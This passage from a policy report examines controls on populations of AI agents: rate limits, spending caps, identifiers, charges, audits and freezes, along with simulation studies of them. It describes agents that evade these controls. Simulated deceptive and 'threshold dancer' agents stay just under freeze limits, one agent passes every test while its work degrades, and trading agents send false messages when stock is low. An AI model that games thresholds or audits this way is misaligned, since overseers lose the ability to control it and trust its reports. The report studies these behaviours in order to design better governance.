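A limit per owner can be too strict, though. The company that rents out shopping agents might have 10,000 customers. If the company were limited to 100 actions a day, each customer would get an average of one action every 100 days. The marketplace could instead give each customer an allowance, but the company could then invent customers to get more actions, so the marketplace would have to either trust the company's customer list or check it.

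### Identifiers and their price

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent in a market a cryptographic identifier, a code that others can't forge. A central directory would link each identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. No agent could enter the market without an identifier. If an agent broke the rules, the market's operator could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and examine its past transactions.

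This suits a market that can refuse entry. On the open web, Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials to agents. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free, automated certificates for secure connections and became nearly universal. A commercial agent platform can issue identifiers to its own agents but has no incentive to cover anyone else's. People who run agents on their own machines have no equivalent issuer.

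Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult. Without a central service that can reach everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably tell them that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly and reissue them often, which works poorly for an agent that runs for months.

Identifiers prevent people from splitting their usage to get around limits only if one person can't collect dozens of them. Reid and colleagues discuss proof of personhood, under which each person has at most one root credential and every agent's identity traces back to such a credential. The familiar checks use an official document, a phone number or a bank card, and are hard to extend to everyone.

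All this reduces privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, two websites can combine their records and learn that the person shopping for a bicycle is also looking for a divorce lawyer. Cryptography can reduce this exposure. Reid and colleagues describe credentials that prove a single claim, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the balance. A similar scheme could give each person a different pseudonym on each site, so that the marketplace could count one person's accounts without learning who the person is. But ten marketplaces couldn't add up that person's activity, so the flooding agent that spreads its messages over ten sites would again avoid the limit.

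Identity checks also exclude people who have no passport or bank card, or who have good reasons not to show them. The marketplace could admit unidentified agents with a smaller allowance. At ten actions a day, an account that floods earns $0.10, so its owner would need 41 accounts to earn more than the careful agent. A cost of ten cents per account would remove the profit. The careful agent could remain anonymous, since it needs only five actions, but the charity shop would have to identify itself or pay for many accounts.

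### Postage paid in computation

A site that doesn't know who is sending messages, and can't easily collect money, could require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle tied to each message. This method, called proof of work, was proposed for e-mail by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in 1992. Solving the puzzle takes the computer some effort, but the recipient can check the answer almost at once. Somebody who sends ten messages a day barely notices the extra work, while somebody who sends a million needs a great deal of computing power.

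The difficulty of the puzzle is crucial. Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated it in two ways in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*.

They calculate how hard the puzzle must be to make spam unprofitable. If a computer costs $1.75 a day to run and a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message, the spammer must send 1,750 messages a day from each computer to cover the cost. A day has 86,400 seconds, so spam loses money if the puzzle takes more than about 50 seconds per message.

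Their security calculation starts from the fact that spammers can use hijacked computers. Spammers pay nothing for computing on these machines, so the puzzle can limit only how many messages the machines send. With a million hijacked machines, spammers could still send about 1.7 billion messages a day if each message required a 50-second puzzle.

Laurie and Clayton found that both calculations gave a similar puzzle difficulty. They compared it with data from a large internet provider and found that puzzles hard enough to deter spammers would also stop a significant number of honest people from sending their usual mail. With a 50-second puzzle, for example, one computer can send at most 1,728 messages a day, so a club that e-mails a newsletter to 5,000 members would need nearly three days. Spammers using hijacked machines have more computing power than the club and don't pay for it.

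According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable. Later proposals stopped requiring the same work from every sender. Jean Camp and Debin Liu noted that a machine that suddenly starts sending mail is more than 95% likely to be sending spam, and they combined the puzzle with a record of each sender's past behaviour. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested using existing spam filters to decide when to require the puzzle. Both versions spare more honest senders, but they lose what made a uniform puzzle attractive, which was that it required no knowledge of the sender or the message.

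The marketplace would face much the same problem. A price of about $0.006 per action is needed to reverse the spread of flooding. If computing costs five cents an hour, a puzzle that costs the same amount takes just over seven minutes to solve. A careful agent would spend 36 minutes a day on puzzles, and a flooding agent would need five computers running around the clock. The charity shop would need 15 days on one computer to list its 3,000 items, while a fee would cost it $18. The computation would also be wasted, whereas the marketplace could pass a fee on to sellers.

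### Owners who go elsewhere

A limit may push agents elsewhere instead of changing their behavior. This is called leakage, and it affects model providers most. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and run. An owner who runs an agent on such an open-weight model on a private computer needs no model provider, gateway or computing host.

Suppose a provider limits a flooding agent to 100 actions, which leaves its owner with $1 a day. The owner could instead run an open-weight model at home for $2 a day and take 1,000 actions again. If the open model writes equally persuasive messages, the owner makes $8. If it is worse, the outcome depends on how many of its messages succeed:

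- above 0.3%, the owner makes more than $1 and has a reason to leave the provider;
- above 0.6%, the owner makes more than the careful agent's $4, and flooding spreads again.

A provider's limit therefore gets weaker as open models improve or hardware gets cheaper. The marketplace's limit doesn't, because it applies to every message, whichever model wrote it. The owner can leave the marketplace too, but must then find sellers somewhere else.

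Competition among providers can also favour lax rules. At $0.005 per action, a flooding agent spends $5 a day with no limit and $0.50 with a limit of 100 actions a day. A provider with no limit can therefore collect up to ten times as much from the same agent, while the sellers bear the harm. Anthropic's heavy users had a similar choice between providers when OpenAI courted them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a version of this problem in the agents themselves. Safety checks add computing costs and delay, so a careful agent may lose customers to one that skips them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let safer agents charge more. That could work for traits that buyers care about, such as not secretly taking commissions. Buyers have no reason to pay extra for an agent that sends sellers fewer messages, so the marketplace would have to require a certificate for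 that.

Competition is less harmful when the people who suffer are customers of whoever sets the limits. A marketplace that lets agents flood its sellers with messages can lose those sellers, so it has a reason to be strict. The sellers have no such influence over the company whose model writes the messages.

### Three proposals for a wider system

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose governing agents through the design of their markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. These markets can be deliberate or accidental, and they are more or less permeable depending on how much they and the human economy affect each other. The researchers expect a large, accidental and very permeable agent economy if nobody intervenes. A company can't change this alone, because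 permeability depends on what everybody does.

Giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money could make the boundary firmer, so that a crash among agents is less likely to spread. The paper acknowledges that a completely sealed market would be useless, since people want agents to buy real things. It also predicts pressure for ever faster bargaining. If assistants that negotiate more often get better deals, every owner will want more rounds, and people with stronger assistants may gain most. A common rate limit would cap the number of rounds but wouldn't make the assistants equally capable.

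*Distributional AGI Safety* adds rules for the inside of such a market. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues think this might first emerge from a network of specialised agents, which tests of each agent separately could miss. Their framework includes versions of all four controls in this report:

- **Rate limits.** An automatic circuit breaker first slows particular agents or makes their transactions more expensive. In a serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity until an analysis of the problem is complete.
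- **Spending caps.** Agents that cross a danger threshold, for instance by using a disproportionate amount of computing, face strict resource quotas.
- **Cost attribution.** Agents pay for harm to others. An agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text duplicated what was already there, because duplicates make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.
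- **Audits.** Tamper-proof logs let overseers trace an outcome back through a chain of agents. Ordinary users would not necessarily see them.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a population of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. That advantage depends on keeping agents inside the market. The framework also relies on secret thresholds, since agents would learn to stay just below published ones. But an honest owner can't plan around a secret limit, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the operator applies it fairly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure. Many of the measures they propose don't exist yet.

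Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control the copying of AI systems instead of trade. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend central human control of it, which must be "absolute and complete". Besides the problem they compare to antibiotic resistance, they worry that systems that replicate efficiently would eventually take resources people need.

Their standard makes sense for an agent that copies itself without permission, because a single escaped copy could start a new population. But it is hard to see how anyone could meet it when people can already run open-weight models at home and copy an agent's files in seconds. Complete control would probably require governments to monitor private computers. A looser standard is enough for flooding, because a marketplace that stops nine-tenths of the messages spares its sellers most of the harm, even if the remaining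 flooders are harder to catch.

Reid and colleagues don't recommend policies to the Australian government. They offer a range of possible controls and identify who could apply each one, which depends on how the agents are connected:

- One organisation runs all the agents, and can impose any limit it likes.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. The agreement can require limits, and the infrastructure can enforce them through quotas, prices or rationing.
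- Agents meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all. An organisation can restrict its own agents and deal only through trusted services, but it can't bind strangers.

One proposal for shared environments draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can preserve common resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Sellers' attention is a common resource for agents on the marketplace. The penalty for a first offence there might be to halve the agent's allowance, and the penalty for a third might be to close the owner's account.

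The Australian framework is the most practical of the three for an organisation deploying agents now, because it starts from what the organisation can control. For the open internet, it mostly identifies missing institutions, such as an issuer of identifiers and a reputation system that can withstand splitting. Google DeepMind's market rules would fit the shared environment, where an operator can refuse entry. Neither approach would satisfy Müller and colleagues, because agents could still reproduce outside the controlled environments.

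### What the law requires

Current law barely addresses populations of agents. Rana and Singh cite the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and find that many such frameworks concentrate on a system's intended use, capabilities, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. These considerations don't identify when a system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. The NIST framework is voluntary, and the AI Act, though binding, sets no general limit on how many agents an owner may run or how often they may act, and doesn't require every agent to carry an identifier that names its owner.

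Rules for particular industries can apply to agents indirectly. A trading algorithm in Canada needs a licensed broker and an identifier because every trader does. Reid and colleagues note that regulated industries may also require strict control over how an agent behaves while it runs. No comparable rules cover a second-hand marketplace, so its limit of 100 actions would normally be a term of its contract with users, which it can enforce by closing accounts.

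Responsibility for combined harm is less settled. When many agents contribute to a loss, perhaps none of them is fully to blame. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. This would help if fifty purchasing agents belonged to one company, but not if agents with a hundred unrelated owners flooded the same seller, because those owners don't form a firm.

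Emergency action across several platforms is also uncertain. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading, and Reid and colleagues see them as a model for stopping agents when a failure spreads. But no standards body has convened agent platform operators to arrange this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business.

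## What simulations of several controls show

Marketplaces usually apply several controls at once, which makes it hard to tell what each one does. In a simulation, researchers can change one control and keep everything else the same. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) used SWARM, a free simulation program, to test taxes, charges for harm, audits and automatic freezes on populations of five to ten agents. SWARM has no rate limits or spending caps, although a freeze works like a temporary rate limit of zero.

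### How SWARM scores an interaction

At each step, one agent proposes an interaction to another. SWARM estimates the probability p that the interaction is beneficial from four signals, each between −1 and +1:

- progress on the task (40% of the score);
- how often the work had to be redone (20%);
- rejections by checkers and misuse of tools (20%);
- whether the other agent became more or less engaged (20%).

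The program converts the weighted average x into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2x))

An average of 0 gives p = 0.5, and the maximum average of 1 gives p = 0.88. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. A toxicity of 0.300 means that the average accepted interaction has an estimated 30% chance of being harmful. Because p can't exceed 0.88, toxicity can't fall below 0.12.

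Toxicity is a rate, so it doesn't measure the number of harmful interactions. If a rule halved all the messages on the second-hand marketplace, good and bad alike, sellers would suffer half the harm, but toxicity would stay the same.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they haven't calibrated p against human judgements. In one of their trials with language models, agents instructed to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity because their cautious wording looked uncooperative. They also checked whether other weights would change the results, but there they report an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents under the default weights, which is lower than the formula allows.

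Each agent's payoff is its share of the expected surplus, minus any payment to the other agent, the cost of controls and a charge for expected harm, plus a bonus for reputation. For the agent that proposed the interaction:

payoff = θS − τ − c − ρE + wr

- S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻ is the expected surplus, where s⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction and s⁻ the loss from a harmful one.
- θ is the proposer's share of the surplus, and τ is what it pays the other agent.
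- c is the cost of taxes, audits and similar controls.
- E = (1 − p) × h is the expected harm to outsiders, where h is the size of the harm, and ρ is the fraction of it that the agent pays for.
- r is the agent's reputation, and w is the weight that reputation carries.

The other agent receives (1 − θ)S and the payment τ, and bears its own costs and harm charge.

In the baseline scenario, two agents together gain 2 from a beneficial interaction and lose 1 from a harmful one, and they split the surplus equally. Outsiders lose 2 from a harmful interaction. If the probability p that an interaction is beneficial is 0.7, the expected surplus is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, or 0.55 for each agent, while the expected loss to outsiders is 0.6.

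Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless that harm is deducted from the payoffs. According to SWARM's website, populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. The website describes this as a measurement artefact that disappears once at least half of the harm is deducted from each agent's payoff, at which point the fully honest populations do 43% better.

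### Seven scenarios

The simulated agents follow scripts. Honest agents try to do the task well. Opportunistic agents maximise their immediate payoff with little effort, and deceptive agents make poor work look good. Adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. Adaptive adversarial agents do the same but behave well for a while after a freeze. Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean history, and some copy their partner's last move. "Threshold dancers" keep their scores just good enough to avoid a freeze.

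| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Toxicity that triggers a freeze | Interactions audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 0% | None | None |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Adversarial red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
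| Misalignment sweep | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Threshold dancer | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Collusion detection | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | None |

Each scenario lasted 20 rounds of 15 steps. Aiersilan and Savitt ran each one with five seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's random draws) and averaged the results.

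Toxicity was 0.300 in both the baseline and the strict scenario, but welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules (108.5 against 181.4). Aiersilan and Savitt call this the cost of governance. But the scenarios also differed in their agents and payoffs. In the strict scenario, four of the seven agents were not honest, including one that was adversarial, compared with two of five in the baseline. The strict rules may therefore have held a worse population to the same toxicity. They also reduced the number of interactions considerably, so fewer harmful ones took place.

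In the red-team scenario, where half the agents were adversarial, interactions stopped after an early period of exploitation. Average toxicity was still only 0.308 because it covers only the interactions before the collapse. According to SWARM's software page, which draws on a larger set of scenarios, populations collapse when 37.5% to 50% of the agents are adversarial. Adjusting the controls delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and the page identifies collusion detection as the critical control.

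The threshold-dancer scenario had the highest welfare of any scenario, at 354.8, but its toxicity was 0.353 and all five runs failed the safety criteria. The paper doesn't split this total for eight agents by type, so it isn't clear whether the dancers earned more than their honest partners. The total also leaves out most of the harm. Under the payoff formula, the average interaction produced a surplus of 0.94 and expected harm of 0.71, for a net benefit of about 0.24, compared with 0.50 in the baseline.

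It is unclear how close the dancers came to the limit, because Aiersilan and Savitt give the freeze threshold as about 0.35 in their discussion but 0.80 in their settings for this scenario. An agent in the marketplace might use the same tactic, stopping at 99 complaints if it faces a freeze at 100.

### Changing one control at a time

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied each control separately. The settings in the table appear to start from the strict scenario, so the table compares the same agents under the same payoffs.

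| Control | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Share of interactions audited | 0% | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 25% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 107 |
| Toxicity that triggers a freeze | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The tax cost agents a great deal and did not improve safety. Audits had almost no effect on either measure, and the small differences are well within the variation between runs. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that a few audits may deter as much as many would, or that the penalties are too small. A simpler explanation is that agents with fixed scripts can't respond to the risk of a penalty, so audits can't deter them.

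Of these controls, only freezes clearly reduced toxicity. Compared with the loosest threshold, a threshold of 0.35 cut toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. A threshold of 0.20 was worse on both measures, probably because it froze honest agents too. In the check with different weights, honest agents' toxicity averaged about 0.26, between the two thresholds. Only one of the five thresholds tested supports a middle setting, so the best value could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.50.

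Letting reputations fade slightly increased toxicity and reduced welfare. Toxicity was 0.292 and welfare was 118 when agents kept their full reputation from round to round, compared with 0.303 and 108 when reputations lost 30% each round. Part of the fall in welfare is automatic, since reputation adds to an agent's payoff.

Charging agents for harm lowered welfare from +262 with no charge to −67 with the full charge (ρ = 1), but toxicity stayed at 0.315. Both parties to an interaction pay the charge, so at ρ = 1 they pay for the same harm twice. At ρ = 0.5 their combined payments equal the harm, and welfare was still +97, which means the population did more good than harm.

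Toxicity was identical to four decimal places at every level of the charge. The agents evidently had the same interactions each time, and the charge changed only the accounts.

### Why fixed agents can't show selection

These experiments left out the two main ways that charges, taxes and audits could work, so the results don't show that such controls are useless. Agents or owners could change what they do in response, or owners could copy the agents that do best under the new rule. SWARM's scripted agents mostly couldn't respond, and its populations didn't evolve.

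A calculation with the baseline payoffs shows how much this matters. Suppose half the agents are careful, with p = 0.75, and half are careless, with p = 0.6 but twice as many interactions. Without a charge, a careful agent earns 0.625 and a careless one earns 0.8. With ρ = 0.3, they earn 0.475 and 0.32 respectively. If owners copy agents in proportion to earnings, as in the flooding example, four rounds give the following results.

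| Population | Charge (ρ) | Careless share after four rounds | Toxicity after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 or 0.3 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Evolving | 0 | 73% | 0.38 |
| Evolving | 0.3 | 17% | 0.29 |

The charge reverses the direction of selection, but a researcher who studied only the fixed population would conclude that it had no effect on safety.

Letting agents refuse bad deals also changes the outcome. Ignoring reputation and other costs, an agent in the baseline breaks even at p = 0.33 with no charge, at p = 0.60 when ρ = 0.5, and at p = 0.71 under the full charge (ρ = 1). The average interaction in the charging experiment had p = 0.685, so both sides lost money on it under the full charge, but the agents kept interacting.

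In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with an adaptive acceptance threshold. Compared with a fixed threshold, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered by 137%. Both changes are in the direction predicted by the break-even figures. Those figures also suggest that ρ = 1 is too high, since agents would refuse interactions with p between 0.60 and 0.71 that do more good than harm.

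Language models don't behave like the scripted agents either. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents made, and earned similar payoffs. In a market with deceptive partners, GPT-4o mini refused about 73 of 80 possible trades. A control that hardly affects the first kind of agent could stop the second from trading at all. Aiersilan and Savitt call these trials preliminary because a limited budget kept them small.

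### What a fair test of selection would need

A fair test would start every condition with the same agents and payoffs, then let owners copy the agents that do well. This copying could be modeled on the imitating users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, with occasional random changes to introduce new types. Such a population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix, so researchers need to average over many rounds rather than rely on the final one.

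A rule that makes everyone poorer can slow selection in a real population, even if it favours neither type of agent, because users may be less likely to copy a better-off user when the gap in earnings is smaller. In a common model, the chance of copying is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in the two users' earnings. If the flooding agent earns $10 and the careful agent earns $4, the chance is 99.8%. If a rule cut both incomes to a tenth, the gap would be $0.60 and the chance would fall to 65%. The simple formula for shares gives the same result in both cases, because the ratio of earnings stays at 2.5.

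Tests on fixed agents can even show an effect in the wrong direction. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared language models with an evolving population of simple strategies in games where players can cooperate or defect. As the stakes rose, players that always defect took over the evolving population, while the share of language-model play that fit this pattern fell. The paper warns that this is only a contrast between two different things and does not test one against the other.

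A fair test also needs a neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues added to their arithmetic markets. Researchers would have to let owners evade the rules, such as by opening more accounts, and measure the total harm to outsiders separately from the agents' earnings.

Finally, the controls need testing together. Four controls that are either on or off give 16 combinations, or 80 runs with five seeds each. Scripted agents need little computing power for this, and the SWARM study ran them on a laptop, but hundreds of language-model agents need more. Most studies limit the computation by staying small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, finds that research on economic agents often uses markets with two agents who interact in a fixed way.

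### What tight budgets may do to behaviour

Spending caps could also change how an agent behaves when it is short of money. Pasichnyk (2026) tested a related kind of pressure in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, whose title refers to a finding from psychology that performance is best under moderate stress.

Pasichnyk placed sixteen agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid of 81 squares with eight sources of food. Each turn, an agent could gather, move, trade, attack, rest or train, and then used up a fixed amount of food as upkeep. An agent that ran out of food died. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and raised the upkeep.

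| Upkeep per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Total trades peaked at medium pressure, and Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation follows the same curve as human performance. Total attacks fell as upkeep rose. But agents died sooner at high upkeep, so they had less time to act. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%. Agents completed 0.48 trades per turn at an upkeep of 5 and 0.40 at an upkeep of 7, so cooperation also declined much less than total trades did.

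In an earlier series with upkeep of 8 to 15, the agents died within 5 to 12 turns and spent most of those turns moving in search of food. The amount of food also varied, so upkeep may not be the only cause.

Pasichnyk also tried a milder form of competition, in which food was easy to find but agents needed a partner's consent to reproduce. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns, and 12 of 19 were alive at the end. This could suggest that agents behave better when they need others to choose them than when they need to avoid ruin. However, Pasichnyk ran this setting only once, with a smaller grid and extra actions such as sending messages. Nearly all the other settings also had only one run, and the model is now old.

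In other experiments, the response to scarcity depended on the model. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more, while GPT-4.1 mini often tried to reproduce and rarely shared. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the jobs available to its agents from 12 to 6 a round. The larger models then stayed active for fewer rounds than before, while the three small ones lasted to the end. A tight budget could favour small models in the same way, whether or not their work is better.

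Scarcity may also make agents less honest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that the odds of a trading agent sending a misaligned message, such as a false statement to another trader, were 58% higher when its stock was low. When other language models judged the messages, the increase was only 31% to 36% and no longer statistically significant. The agents may have misled others to obtain goods, or simply checked their facts less carefully.

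*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents that shared a fishery write their own rules, which software then enforced. The rules could set catch limits, move money between agents or expel a member. Agents were much less willing to expel one another when the group started with savings. An owner who wants to limit spending might therefore do better to let unused budget carry over than to let it expire each day. However, none of these experiments used a spending cap, and having to stop until the next morning is different from dying.

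### Permissions that depend on audits

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes making an agent's spending cap depend on how well it does in audits. Three tests, each scored between 0 and 1, measure whether the agent keeps to its constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it resists invented facts, and whether it revises its position in an ethical dilemma when the circumstances change.

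An agent's lowest score determines its tier. If the third tier requires 0.7 on every test, an agent with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 can't enter it. Agents in low tiers may do only small, pre-approved tasks. Agents in higher tiers may negotiate contracts, start helpers and eventually modify themselves. Each tier caps the total penalties an agent could owe on its open contracts.

An agent's permissions shrink over time unless it passes new audits. The system multiplies each score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification. At λ = 0.01 per day, a score of 0.80 drops below 0.70 after 13 days. Random audits also become more likely the longer an agent goes without one, and the system immediately demotes an agent that fails. An agent that delegates a task remains liable for it, and a chain of agents can take only tasks that its lowest-ranked member could take.

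| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent's exposure stays below its tier's ceiling | Proved, assuming somebody enforces the ceilings |
| Agents can't reach a higher tier by pooling their strengths | Proved for chains of delegation that the system records |
| Owners gain more from improving audit scores than capability | Proved only if pay depends on the tier alone |
| Overall safety never falls as the economy grows | The proof has a gap |
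| Audit scores predict good conduct in real markets | Proposed |
| The system works when agents try to exploit it | Proposed |

The limit on exposure follows directly from the rules. It applies to each registered agent separately, so an owner with ten identities has ten limits, much like the owner who floods the marketplace from ten accounts.

The second theorem, about incentives, assumes that capability does not affect an agent's income within a tier. In practice, a more capable agent would probably finish more contracts. The theorem also ignores the cost of improving a score, and an improvement earns the agent nothing until its score crosses a threshold.

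The theorem about overall safety fails in a simple case. Baxi measures safety as agents' average robustness, weighted by exposure. Suppose the economy has one agent with a robustness of 0.9 and $100 of exposure. If an agent with a robustness of 0.6 and the same exposure joins, safety falls to 0.75, even though the new agent passed its audit and stayed within its ceiling.

Baxi argues that capability tests can't replace these audits because the two kinds of score are unrelated. One piece of evidence is a correlation of only 0.083 between model size and resistance to invented facts, but it comes from nine models, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The system would also exclude much creative and strategic work, because it would admit only tasks whose results software can check.

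The paper contains no simulation, but Baxi has since built a prototype, and *cgae solana* describes a version that runs on a test network of the Solana blockchain. In the basic simulation, a coin flip determines whether a task succeeds, so it can't show whether agents with high audit scores do better work. *Live Simulation Runner* describes a more realistic version, in which language models carry out the tasks, software and other models check the results, and the cost of tokens comes out of each agent's balance.

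### Which controls work together

A charge for harm works best when agents can refuse deals. SWARM's scripted agents paid the charge and carried on, while agents with adaptive acceptance responded to the same charge by avoiding bad deals. In the marketplace, owners could respond to a charge only if they knew which messages had incurred it, so they would need itemised bills.

Audits need consequences to work. Checking more interactions had no effect in SWARM, whereas in Baxi's design a failed audit immediately lowers the agent's ceiling. The audit also makes up for a weakness of the cap, which on its own favours cheap agents regardless of quality. SWARM shows what can go wrong without such a check. A simulated agent cut its costs by 98% while its work deteriorated, and it still passed every pass-or-fail test. Measures that tracked the average quality of its work over time detected the decline.

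A freeze and a charge complement each other. A freeze stops an agent that is willing to pay for the harm it does, but it doesn't affect agents just under the threshold. A charge that rises with harm gives those agents a reason to do less harm.

A percentage tax on earnings mostly adds cost, because it takes the same share from agents that flood others with messages as from careful agents. A fixed charge per message falls mainly on the agents that flood.

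Two limits on the same activity can also be redundant. At the usual cost of $0.005 per action, a cap of $1 a day allows 200 actions, so it adds nothing to a rate limit of 100 actions a day. The cap becomes useful if a fault raises the cost to $0.05 per action. It then stops the agent after 20 actions, while the rate limit alone would let it spend $5.
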